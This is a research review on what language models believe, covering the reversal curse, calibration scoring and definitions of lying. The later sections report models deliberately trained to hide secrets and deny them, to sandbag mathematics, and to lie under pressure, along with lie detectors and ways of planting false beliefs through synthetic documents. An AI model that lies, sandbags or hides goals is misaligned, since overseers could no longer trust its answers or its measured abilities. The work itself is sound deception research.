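γ(P) = the share of statements x, among those the model does not disbelieve, for which Pr(P | x) stays above the threshold for belief

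Average stability was typically 0.88 for cities, 0.71 for medicines and 0.74 for word meanings. The probability of P alone explained less than half of the variation in γ. When Dies and colleagues compared beliefs with similar probabilities and repeatedly challenged the models about them, the less stable beliefs changed more in 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject. This would be hard to explain if each score were an isolated fact about one sentence.

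### The reversal curse

The best-known failure of inference involves claims that entail each other. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", each in 30 paraphrases that kept the description before the name. The largest model named the right person 96.7% of the time when given the description, but gave the right description only 0.1% of the time when given the name. Facts trained with the name first were just as hard to reverse, and the right name was no more probable after the description than a random name.

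The effect was weaker for real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when asked about the parents it had named, it could identify the child only 33% of the time. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but did not name Cruise as her son. When the original fact was in the prompt, models reversed it easily, much as they are more coherent within a single chat.

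*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains that the curse arises because training on "A is B" directly reinforces predicting B after A, but not predicting A after B. Researchers have found several remedies. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) also trained models on text with the word order reversed, leaving names intact. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) changed only the training data and raised a 1-billion-parameter model from almost no correct reversals to 50%.

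Training that enables a model to recall facts in reverse may still leave each fact and its reverse stored separately. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models to fill in hidden words, which lets them learn from the text on both sides of a gap. On facts about fictional celebrities, accuracy in reverse was 86.4% for a version of BERT and 45.0% for a Gemma model with similar training, compared with almost zero for ordinary next-word training. Accuracy fell to 0% when the models never had to predict the name that came first in a fact during training. The activations for a fact and its reverse were also far apart, and in the Gemma model a linear probe could not distinguish fact-to-reverse shifts in activations from shifts between unrelated facts. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models had probably learned two entries instead of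 one fact, though a linear probe could have missed a more complicated link between the entries.

The reversal curse is weaker evidence against the third view than it first appears, because a question like "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" tests whether a model can retrieve a name. A model that fails might still answer "yes" with high confidence to "Is Tom Cruise the son of Mary Lee Pfeiffer?", which supplies both names. It would then resemble people who can spell "dreamt" but can't think of a word ending in "mt", the kind of case that fragmentation was meant to explain. To show that confidence differs, researchers would have to compare yes-or-no judgments of the two sentences.

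### Planted facts

Giving a model a new belief lets researchers see which of its other beliefs change. If a model comes to believe P, it should be at least as confident in whatever P entails as it is in P. Early tests of these "ripple effects" covered simple logical implications. The results could be inconsistent, as they were for the model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested consequences further removed from the planted claim. They planted 24 false beliefs in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, including that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They did this with a persuasive prompt, a direct edit to the network's weights, or training on about 40,000 synthetic documents (invented articles, textbooks and other texts written as if the claim were true). Then they gave the model tasks that never mentioned the claim, such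 as writing code for a smart oven, describing safety rules for a commercial bakery, or estimating what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment.

Direct edits often changed only one aspect of the belief. Prompts and synthetic documents both changed what the model believed about distant consequences, but the effects of prompts tended to disappear when someone challenged the model. Beliefs from documents usually persisted, even when the researchers told the model that it had been trained on something false. The exceptions were claims that contradict basic science. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

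These results suggest that training can change more than a model's confidence in a single sentence. They are weaker evidence that the model worked out the consequences itself. The researchers wrote the documents from a detailed description of a world where the claim is true, and that description included some of the claim's implications, so the model may have read about a consequence instead of inferring it. Most of the consequences were also causal or probabilistic. For example, hotter ovens make higher maintenance costs likely but don't logically guarantee them.

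Training on synthetic documents can also change beliefs unrelated to the planted one. In *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on documents meant to give it an unrelated hidden habit, and it became much more likely to treat fiction as fact. It gave Tyrell Corporation, a company from the film *Blade Runner*, a 53% chance of being real, up from 3%, and Harry Potter a 55% chance, up from 1%. Their alternative, which they call grafting, trains the base model on the documents and then adds the resulting change in weights to the assistant. With grafting, the two figures rose only to 18% and 25%. In a separate test with five false facts, grafting raised the model's belief score from 10 to 82 out of 100, compared with 93 for direct training, and did less damage elsewhere.

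The study did not test whether models accept the logical consequences of a planted fact. It does show that such a test has to control for a general shift towards accepting invented claims, which could also lead a model to accept those consequences. Researchers should therefore also ask about similarly plausible claims that the planted fact does not support, and count only the difference in acceptance between the two.

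### No belief, irrational belief or finer content

Despite these failures, models' scores bear some relation to logic. Guaranteed profits from betting against their forecasts are usually small, stability predicts how a model responds to challenge, and coherence improves greatly when related questions are asked in the same chat. An interpretationist therefore need not take the failures as evidence that models have no beliefs, as they would if the scores bore no relation to logic.

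People break these rules too. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, most participants judged a woman named Linda more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, although being the first entails being the second. Few philosophers conclude that the participants had no beliefs about her. Comparing how often people and models make such errors would be more informative, but *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* did not give its questions to people, and Berglund and colleagues left open whether people also have a reversal curse.

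Hofweber and colleagues distinguish being *arational* from being *irrational*. A toaster is arational because norms of rationality don't apply to it, while a person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because the norms apply and the person fails to meet them. They consider base models arational. Training text contains contradictions, so a base model that assigned more than 50% probability to both a claim and its negation might be predicting that text well.

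They argue that the norms do apply to a model trained to be truthful, because incoherent credences are needlessly inaccurate. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.6 in a claim and 0.6 in its negation. The Brier score, a standard measure of inaccuracy, adds up the squared distance of each credence from the truth. Whichever of the two is true, the total is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would score 0.50 in either case, so the model could have been more accurate without knowing anything more about the world. The general mathematical version of this argument, due to the philosopher James Joyce, shows that every incoherent set of credences has a coherent rival that is more accurate whatever the truth is.

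It is still difficult to tell whether contradictions come from a fault in a particular model. An assistant starts out as a base model, and Hofweber and colleagues point out that its contradictions may come from having learned contradictory text well. To separate the two causes, researchers would need to train a model from scratch on text whose consistency they control. Hofweber and colleagues report early results of this kind, in which a model's probabilities reflected how incoherent its training text was.

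On the remaining reading, the model's beliefs have finer contents than sets of possible worlds. "Uriah Hawthorne composed 'Abyssal Melodies'" and its reverse would then express two propositions, and a model could be confident of one and not the other. Coda-Forno and colleagues' finding of separate entries fits this reading well but doesn't establish it, because a network may store one fact in two places, just as an encyclopedia can record one fact under two headings.

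Dividing contents more finely allows a model to be more confident that an event happened in April 1912 than that it happened in 1912, but gives no reason to expect this. If the model recognises that the first claim entails the second, as its answers within a single chat suggest, the mismatch is a failure of reasoning however finely we divide the contents. The third view therefore works best as an account of a model's credences within one conversation. Across conversations it is at most an approximation, which seems fairly close for some forecasts and much less close for facts that a model has learned in only one direction.

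## What a calibration score measures

Researchers usually summarise a model's calibration in a single number, and that number depends on how they sort answers into propositions. The most common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers divide the range of confidence into bins, such as 0.7 to 0.8, and average the gap between accuracy and confidence over the bins:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

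Here n_b is the number of questions in bin b, and N is the total number of questions.

Suppose a model answers each of ten questions about dates 100 times, and its answers to each question divide in the same proportions as in the *Titanic* example. The most common answer is always a year alone, and that year is right for eight of the ten questions. All ten questions fall into one bin, so the ECE is the gap between average confidence and accuracy. A lenient grader accepts any answer with the right year. A strict grader uses the full date as the reference answer and accepts only answers in the same group as that date.

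| Partition | Confidence | Gap, lenient grader | Gap, strict grader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strings | 0.28 | 0.52 too low | 0.28 too high |
| Strict paraphrase classes | 0.42 | 0.38 too low | 0.42 too high |
| Year | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The lenient grader gives an accuracy of 0.80 under every partition. The strict grader gives 0 for strings and for paraphrase classes, because a bare year is never a paraphrase of a full date. The model can therefore look badly underconfident, overconfident or perfectly calibrated on the same 1,000 answers.

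### B-calibration

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) includes the partition in the definition of calibration. Its "collapsing function" B takes a question x and an answer z and returns one of K classes. B can group answers by meaning, year or anything else. As in semantic entropy, the probability of a class k, written π_x(k), is the total probability of the strings in it.

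The model's confidence is the probability of its leading class, k*. The model counts as correct if B puts the reference answer y in that class too, which is how the strict grader worked. A model is B-calibrated if, for every level of confidence c,

P(B(x, y) = k* | π_x(k*) = c) = c

This is the ordinary definition of calibration, applied to the classes that B creates. B can group answers by exact string, by strict paraphrase or by year, so one model has a separate calibration score for each choice of B.

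### Why learning to predict text can produce calibration

The main theorem connects B-calibration to the loss that a base model minimises in training. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.7 on some questions but is right on only 60% of them. An obvious correction is to lower the probability of every string in the leading class whenever the model's confidence is 0.7. Corrections of this kind multiply the probability of each string in the leading class by

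exp(τ(c))

and then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The function τ gives an adjustment between −1 and 1 for each level of confidence c. The theorem states that a model is perfectly B-calibrated exactly when no such correction would lower its average loss.

This follows from how the loss divides up. One part depends on the probability of the reference answer's class, and the other depends on the probability of its wording within that class. The corrections raise or lower the leading class as a whole, so they don't affect the second part. If the model is right on a share a of the questions, and a correction changes its confidence to c′, the part of the loss that changes is

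−a log c′ − (1 − a) log(1 − c′)

This part of the loss is lowest when c′ equals a. In the example, a τ of −0.44 lowers the confidence from 0.7 to 0.6 and reduces it from 0.696 to 0.673. If confidence already equals accuracy at every level, no correction helps.

The theorem doesn't establish that real models are calibrated. For that, Nakkiran and colleagues offer a conjecture: a base model will be B-calibrated if it can predict, before it starts to answer, how its own answers will be distributed over the classes. It doesn't need to know which class is correct. The argument has three steps with different levels of support:

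| Step | Support |
| --- | --- |
| If a model can predict the classes of its answers, it can easily learn the corrections | Proof of a weaker claim |
| Training leaves no easily learned correction that would lower the loss | Assumption, with a related theorem about small networks |
| If no correction would lower the loss, the model is B-calibrated | Proof |

The difficulty in the first step is that a model writes one token at a time. To make answers of "1912" less likely, it has to adjust its probabilities from the first token onwards. The correction multiplies the probability of each possible next token by

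1 + (exp(τ) − 1)·g

where g is the chance that an answer continuing with that token will end up in the leading class. An answer that begins "It sank" could name any year, so the model needs an estimate of g to make the right adjustment. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit could calculate the correction from these estimates. However, a network may be able to represent a correction without ever learning it.

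The assumption in the second step is plausible because it requires only that no easy improvement to the model remains, not that the model is the best possible predictor. But it concerns the text the model trained on, and researchers measure calibration on separate sets of questions. So Nakkiran and colleagues also have to assume that a base model treats these questions as if they came from its training text. They expect that second assumption to fail for TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

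### Tests on base models and assistants

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 experiments on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets each of factual questions and mathematics problems, and sampled 50 answers to each question at a temperature of 1. They prompted the models for a word or phrase, a full sentence or, for mathematics, step-by-step reasoning followed by an answer.

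Nearly all the base models, including models with fewer than a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence. More accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. The style of the answer also made little difference to calibration, as the conjecture predicts if a model represents roughly what it will say before the wording is fixed.

Many of the instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. The most informative comparison was between three versions of Mistral 7B. The base model and a version trained further on example conversations were both fairly well calibrated. A third version, which also learned from comparisons between preferred and rejected responses, was much worse calibrated. This fits the theory, since only the preference training used a different loss from ordinary text prediction.

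Reasoning before answering also disrupted calibration on mathematics problems, but it made base models *under*confident. The most common answer was almost always correct, while its share of the attempts was well below 1. For example, if 60 of 100 attempts reach the right number and the other 40 scatter over many wrong ones, the most common answer is right but has a confidence of only 0.6. A model usually can't predict its final answer to a hard problem before working through it, so the conjecture gives no reason to expect calibration here.

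Nakkiran and colleagues tested this explanation more directly by training small add-ons to five Qwen2.5 models. Each add-on had to predict the distribution of the model's own final answers from the question alone. The model's calibration tended to be poor where the add-on predicted badly. But the test covered only 15 combinations of model and answer style. In most of the bad cases the model reasoned before answering, so something else about reasoning could have caused both the bad predictions and the poor calibration.

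### Can several partitions pass at once?

Base models seem to be calibrated once we group their answers by meaning, but this doesn't show that the paraphrase view is right. The theorem holds for any B, and under the conjecture, the model should be calibrated for any classes it can easily predict. If a base model can easily predict the first letter of its answer, it should be calibrated for first letters too, but that wouldn't mean its confidence is about letters.

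The groups in these experiments were also looser than strict paraphrase classes. For sentence answers, a language model first extracted a core answer and was instructed to reduce "Seattle, Washington" to "Seattle". For factual questions, it then judged whether two responses agreed on the answer. By that standard, "1912" and "15 April 1912" could reasonably go in the same group, as they do under the third view for the claim about the year.

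A model can be calibrated under several partitions at once. Suppose it always replies with a full date, and gives its leading day a probability of 0.6, its leading month 0.7 and its leading year 0.8. If it is right about the day on 60% of questions, the month on 70% and the year on 80%, it is calibrated under all three partitions. The third view can explain this easily, because one distribution over possible worlds gives a credence for the day, the month and the year. The string view can explain it too, because a perfect forecaster of text would be B-calibrated for every B, and its forecasts would match the truth wherever writers usually get the answer right.

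A partition can even pass a calibration test without measuring confidence in the claim we care about. In the *Titanic* example, the bare year has a share of 0.42 under strict paraphrase. A model with this share would be B-calibrated if the reference answer was the same bare year on 42% of such questions. But the share would then predict how specific the reference answer is as well as which year it gives, so it would not be a credence that the ship sank in 1912.

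Calibration under one partition doesn't guarantee calibration under another, either. Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating model calibration in classification*, studied classifiers with a fixed list of classes. If all of a classifier's probabilities are jointly calibrated, they stay calibrated however we merge the classes. But probabilities that are calibrated after merging may not be jointly calibrated over the original classes, which is why *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) treats a fixed grouping as a "lens" on one aspect of calibration.

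B-calibration is weaker than joint calibration because it checks only the most probable class. Suppose a model gives one month a probability of 0.5, another month in the same year 0.3, and a month in a different year 0.2. If the first month is correct half the time and the second month is correct the other half, the model is calibrated by month. It is not calibrated by year, because its confidence in the year is 0.8 and its accuracy is 1.

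These experiments are good evidence that a base model's probabilities contain accurate information about the answers to questions, and that this information remains when the wording changes. They don't favour the paraphrase view over the others, because all the views are consistent with the results.

### Post-training and open-ended answers

OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was less well calibrated after post-training than before. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, found a similar pattern across five families of models. When asked to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter, many instruction-tuned models put nearly all their probability on one option, whether or not it was right. Mistral models were an exception. Among reasoning models, gpt-oss and Magistral also gave extreme probabilities, but DeepSeek-R1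 and Qwen3 mostly did not. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) studied four open models chosen partly because they were notably badly calibrated after post-training, so they illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is.

Müller and colleagues also found a result that conflicts with those on open-ended answers. When models wrote long answers to scientific questions, agreement between ten samples was well calibrated, even for instruction-tuned and reasoning models. The partition may explain part of the difference. For multiple-choice questions, Müller and colleagues asked about each option separately, so the only classes were "this option is correct" and "this option is incorrect", and wrong answers couldn't scatter across several classes. One of their main summaries was also the correlation between confidence and accuracy, which would be perfect even for a model whose confidence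 was always 0.2 too high. Neither point fully resolves the conflict, because they also found good calibration on arithmetic problems with open-ended numerical answers.

Wang and colleagues tested five commercial assistants on open-ended questions with a framework called Sem-ECE, which groups 50 responses to each question by the answer they give. Researchers usually pick the most common answer and measure its share with the same samples, which exaggerates confidence. If a model is evenly split between 1911 and 1912, one year will usually lead by chance in ten samples, and the leader's share will average 0.62 instead of 0.50. Sem-ECE can instead pick the answer with half of the samples and measure its share in the other half, which averages 0.50 in this example. This method can underestimate confidence, because the first half may pick an answer that isn't the model's most likely one. Both methods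 approach the true share as the number of samples grows.

These are the results on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, agreement between samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 0.23 | 0.61 | 0.35 |
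| Mistral Large | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.51 |

Agreement between samples had a lower error than stated confidence did for 12 of the 15 combinations of model and question set. But its errors were still large, from 0.17 to 0.67, so grouping answers by meaning doesn't make assistants well calibrated. Newer models have since replaced several of the models tested, and the results may not hold for the newer ones.

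The result for Claude Opus 4.6 shows why it matters what each score is about. The model's leading answer had an average share of about 0.84 but was right only 48% of the time, so the model often repeated the same mistake. Its stated confidence was closer to its accuracy. Wang and colleagues suggest that the stated numbers just happened to be nearer the average accuracy. The model may instead have had some information about which of its repeated answers were wrong. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to check whether the stated numbers were lower for the wrong answers.

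The answer a model ranks highest can even depend on how its confidence is measured. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, considered ten candidate answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions. They compared the candidate Qwen3-8B was most likely to generate with the one it was most likely to accept as correct, and the two matched on only 592 questions. They think models tend to accept an unfamiliar claim simply because it appears in the prompt. For example, a model with no information about an actor might assign 60% confidence to "born in 1980" and also to "born in 1990".

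Their remedy divides the confidence in a claim by the total confidence in that claim and its rivals, which would give 0.6 / 1.2 = 0.5 for each year. A rival counts only to the extent that it contradicts the original claim, so a more specific answer such as "April 1912" would not count against "1912". The full method averages this score with agreement between samples. It reduced the ECE by an average of 0.077 on trivia and 0.092 on SimpleQA compared with the best alternative.

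### Calibration as evidence of belief

Confidence scores can be perfectly calibrated without helping to tell which answers are correct. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* gives the simplest case. If a model is right on 80% of a set of questions, a program that reports 0.80 for every answer has a calibration error of zero. Vaicenavicius and colleagues prove more generally that, for any feature of the question, such as its topic or length, reporting how often the model is right on questions with that feature gives calibrated probabilities, however uninformative the feature is.

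Post-trained models can come close to this case by accident. Müller and colleagues point out that if a model's scores all fall within a narrow range near its average accuracy, its ECE will be low even though the scores no longer distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Calibration also depends on the set of questions. Suppose half of the questions are about history and half about chemistry, and the model gets 95% of the history questions right and 65% of the chemistry questions. If it gives every answer a confidence of 0.80, it is perfectly calibrated on the whole set, but its confidence is 0.15 too low for history and 0.15 too high for chemistry. Adding chemistry questions to a test can therefore change a model's calibration score without changing its credence that the *Titanic* sank in 1912.

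Even a base model with no knowledge can meet some definitions of calibration. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, showed that, at least for facts with no pattern to learn, such as birthdays, a calibrated base model must state false "facts" at a rate close to the share of such facts that appear exactly once in the training text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended this result with a simpler condition, which compares the total probability a model gives to all strings above a certain probability with the true frequency of those strings. This is another choice of partition, with only two classes. A model that gives every string the same probability satisfies the condition perfectly.

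Calibrated scores can also conflict, so that no single set of credences could explain them. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) gives an example in which an event happens half the time. A model gives the event a probability of 1 whenever it happens and 0 whenever it doesn't, but always gives a probability of 0.5 that it *won't* happen. Both scores are calibrated, but they add up to 1.5 in some cases and 0.5 in others, so no single coherent credence can match both. Calibration and coherence also diverged in practice in the C1 tests.

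Kato proves that calibration requires coherence on average, so researchers can detect some miscalibration without knowing any correct answers. Kato cites an audit of Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, in which the probabilities of three mutually exclusive labels added up to 1.14 on average. The probabilities for at least one label must be miscalibrated, since the labels' true frequencies can't add up to more than 1. Similarly, if a model's average score for claims about the month is higher than its average for the claims about the year that they entail, at least one of the two sets is miscalibrated. Coherence doesn't prove calibration, because coherent scores can still be completely wrong.

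Poor calibration isn't evidence against belief either. Someone who learned history from an unreliable book may have firm beliefs that are often false. Calibration is better evidence of how well a score tracks the truth than of belief, but only when the score also separates right answers from wrong ones.

### What to include in a calibration report

Hu and colleagues want calibration to become a standard part of benchmark results, measured against a target that depends on the task. For factual claims, the target is how often they are correct. For a request to pick a random number from 1 to 10, the target is a probability of 0.1 for each number. GPT-4o's habit of answering "7" misses that target, which is a different kind of failure from misjudging how often factual claims are correct.

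A useful report would therefore include:

- **The partition:** the rule for grouping answers, the judge and its instructions, and what happens to borderline cases. Dixon also specifies how to treat responses that fit none of the groups.
- **The grading:** the reference answers and how specific a correct answer has to be.
- **The method:** whether the score is a stated number, a token probability, agreement between samples or the output of a probe.
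- **The conditions:** the model and its stage of training, the questions and their wording, the temperature and the number of samples.
- **The spread of scores:** how much confidence varies between questions, and whether it is higher for correct answers.

Researchers should also choose the partition before they see the test results. *Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels* (2026) fixes its partition of phrases in advance so that nobody can pick the one that gives the best score. The choice also matters in training. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) rewards models partly for how well agreement between their answers tracks correctness, and it can test agreement by exact match, shared words or another model's judgment.

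A complete report on the ten invented questions could be short: "We asked ten questions of the form 'When did this happen?' 100 times each at temperature 1, and counted an answer as correct if it gave the right year. When we grouped answers by year, the leading answers had an average share of 0.80 and were right on eight of the ten questions. When we grouped them by strict paraphrase, the leading answers had an average share of 0.42. Confidence was the same for every question, so it did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. With only ten questions, the accuracy has a standard error of about 0.13."

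## What a model must believe for a statement to be a lie

On the usual definition, a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false. To find out whether a model lied, researchers must compare what it said with what it believes, and the comparison makes sense only if both concern the same proposition.

Studies of language models add different conditions. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that differs from the model's belief and that the model intends the listener to accept. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) doesn't require an intention to deceive but does require the statement to be false. If a model wrongly believes that the *Titanic* sank in 1911 and says "1912" to mislead someone, it lies under the first definition but not the second.

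S is a lie only if it is incompatible with B, so "S differs from B" is too broad if taken literally. A model that believes the ship sank on 15 April 1912 and says "1912" has expressed a different proposition from the one it believes, but it hasn't lied, because both can be true. Ren and colleagues handle this by fixing a proposition in advance, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%, and using another model to determine which answer each response implies. When the proposition is the rate itself, someone still has to decide whether "11%" contradicts "11.4%".

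A lie also has to be an assertion. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, studied sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." This could be true, but it sounds absurd because people who assert something present themselves as believing it. The absurdity disappears if the speaker is only reading the first half aloud from a worksheet. When twelve language models reasoned first, adding this kind of context raised their acceptance of such sentences by an average of 53 percentage points, compared with 6 points for an ordinary sentence. Rewording the sentences did not raise acceptance. However, the models' reasoning suggested that they were applying a remembered rule about this paradox. The experiment also tested how models judge other speakers, so it doesn't show when a model's own output is an assertion.

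### One denial and three kinds of evidence

Suppose a museum's chatbot tells a visitor, "The *Titanic* did not sink in April 1912." In separate conversations, where the model has no reason to mislead anyone, a researcher makes one of three discoveries. Whether the denial was a lie depends on the discovery and on what confidence attaches to:

| What the model says elsewhere | Strings | Paraphrase classes | Truth conditions | Behaviour as a whole |
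| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Affirms "The *Titanic* sank in April 1912" | Lie | Lie | Lie | Probably a lie |
| Denies that sentence but affirms "The *Titanic* went down in April 1912" | Not a lie | No clear belief | No clear belief | Depends on its other behaviour |
| Affirms "The *Titanic* sank on 15 April 1912", with no question about the month | No evidence of a lie | No evidence of a lie | Lie | Lie if it relies on the date elsewhere |

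The column for strings uses a loose version of the view, on which a model can believe one sentence and disbelieve another that means the same. On the strict version, a model that has only forecasts of text has no belief about the ship, so it can't lie about it.

In the bottom row, a model with a credence of 0.60 in 15 April can have a credence of at most 0.40 in what it told the visitor. But if the visitor's question didn't activate the fragment of the model's beliefs that contained the date, the denial may have been a mistake rather than a lie.

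Even for people, the content of a belief can be vague. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes someone who arrives at work without a keycard and says that it is at home. Smith and colleagues doubt that there is always a fact about whether this person believes the keycard is on the bed, in the bedroom or in a coat pocket. If they are right, there may be no fact about whether "It isn't in my coat" would be a lie.

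The definitions also treat belief as all or nothing. If a model has a credence of 0.55 that the ship sank in April, flatly denying that it did would misrepresent the model's view, but it would be a weaker case of lying than if the credence were 0.99. In practice, how firmly a model must hold a belief for its denial to count as a lie depends on how researchers establish the belief.

### How researchers establish the belief

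The quickest way to identify a model's belief is to ask one neutral question and treat the answer as the belief. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, did this and then asked again under pressure, for example after a threat or in a role-play. If the two answers conflicted, they treated the second as a candidate lie. When GPT-5 reviewed the cases with full information, about 25% of the labels changed.

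Chance can produce many such conflicts. A model that gives one answer 90% of the time and its opposite 10% of the time, with or without pressure, will contradict itself in 18% of pairs of answers. Hopkins and colleagues tested for sycophancy, where a model changes its answer to agree with the user, and noticed that their original labels had counted random changes as sycophantic.

Repeating the neutral question filters out unstable answers. If the question has two possible answers and all the replies have to agree, the researcher will credit the model with a belief this often:

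| Neutral replies | Model that gives one answer 90% of the time | Evenly split model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 73% | 25% |
| 5 | 59% | 6% |

But repeating a question tests only one wording. In MASK, Ren and colleagues ask the model about each proposition three times and, for yes-or-no propositions, add two indirect questions about related details. If the answers conflict, they treat the model as having no belief and don't count anything it says under pressure as a lie. This precaution is sensible, but it would give a perfect honesty score to a model with no stable beliefs. They found that larger models passed the consistency checks more often and that models trained with more computing power lied more (a rank correlation of −0.60 between computing power and honesty). The increase in lying may be partly because larger models have more beliefs to contradict. They also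 calculate lie rates that exclude the cases without a belief.

The lie rates published in 2025 ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2, both since replaced by newer models. The automatic labels matched human labels in 86.4% of 150 examples.

For one of MASK's six categories, researchers don't ask the model about its beliefs. As *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) explains, the prompt supplies the relevant facts. Smith and colleagues describe a prompt in which the model is a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents under the White House, and the US president asks whether they are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that they were, but it also described its own posture and steady gaze, so it was probably writing fiction. MASK would still label the answer dishonest. When Smith and colleagues asked several models about MASK's prompts,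 most of the models found most of the prompts much less plausible than real ones.

Prompts can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very hard to make Gemini abandon the claim. By contrast, telling a model to stop role-playing almost always made it drop a MASK persona. Obedience doesn't seem to explain the difference, because telling Gemini to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. If Gemini came to believe that it was Qwen, saying so wasn't a lie, even though it contradicted what Gemini says elsewhere.

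The most direct evidence that a model is lying comes from the reasoning that many models write before they answer. If a model writes "I know this is false, but I should say it anyway", there is little doubt that it is lying. However, a researcher who relies on this evidence will mislabel as honest every lie that the reasoning doesn't mention. Smith and colleagues expect that more capable models may be able to deceive without writing anything incriminating.

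### Models trained to lie

Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute studied both lies that a prompt asks for and lies that a model learns in training. They tested prompted lies in 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. For each model, they kept only the trivia questions it answered correctly after a neutral prompt, then asked those questions again with prompts that encouraged honesty or lying.

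They also trained 13 models to have a secret and deny it. Some believed the user was a woman, or a man, and adapted their answers accordingly. Others deliberately did badly on mathematics questions in English, or invented citations about AI safety. When asked directly about the secret, the models admitted it in their reasoning but denied it in their reply.

They tested four lie detectors. The first was a language model that read the whole conversation, including the reasoning. The second, the Apollo probe, used the model's activations while it gave its answer. For the third, the Did-You-Lie probe, they asked the model whether it had just lied and used the activations at its "yes" or "no". For the fourth, they asked the model 50 unrelated questions and used the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The table gives medians for the three detectors that used activations or word probabilities. Balanced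 accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

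The AUROCs fell less than accuracy did because they don't depend on a threshold. The Apollo probe still tended to give lies higher scores than honest answers, but the threshold that Cooney and colleagues had set on ordinary text no longer separated them. Accuracy therefore fell partly because the threshold was badly placed and partly because the scores distinguished lies from honest answers less well.

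When a prompt gave an ordinary Qwen model the secret about the user's gender, the Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions detector still performed close to chance, while the Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85. The first two detectors therefore seem to have trouble with this kind of lie whether it comes from training or from a prompt.

The wording of the follow-up question made little difference on average. "Did you lie in the last message?" gave a median of 0.82, and questions about whether the answer was honest or truthful both gave 0.79. For DeepSeek-V3.2, though, asking about honesty instead of lying lowered the score from 0.87 to 0.73. These questions also differ in meaning, since an honest mistake is untruthful but isn't a lie.

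### The circularity of checking beliefs

A model that has learned to say the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It might instead have come to believe the claim, or it might produce the sentence as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive. For most of the families, they found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

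For their own models, they discarded every conversation in which the reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. They also gave some of the models new tasks where the belief mattered but nobody asked about it, such as translating "I was very pleased with the trip" into French, where the form of "pleased" depends on the speaker's gender. The two versions based on Qwen 3.5 and Qwen 3.6 acted on the hidden belief about gender in 60% and 78% of new cases. The models that sandbagged on mathematics reasoned about doing so on 94% of new questions. A rate below 100% is not strong evidence that a model lacks the belief, because the model could often answer reasonably without using it.

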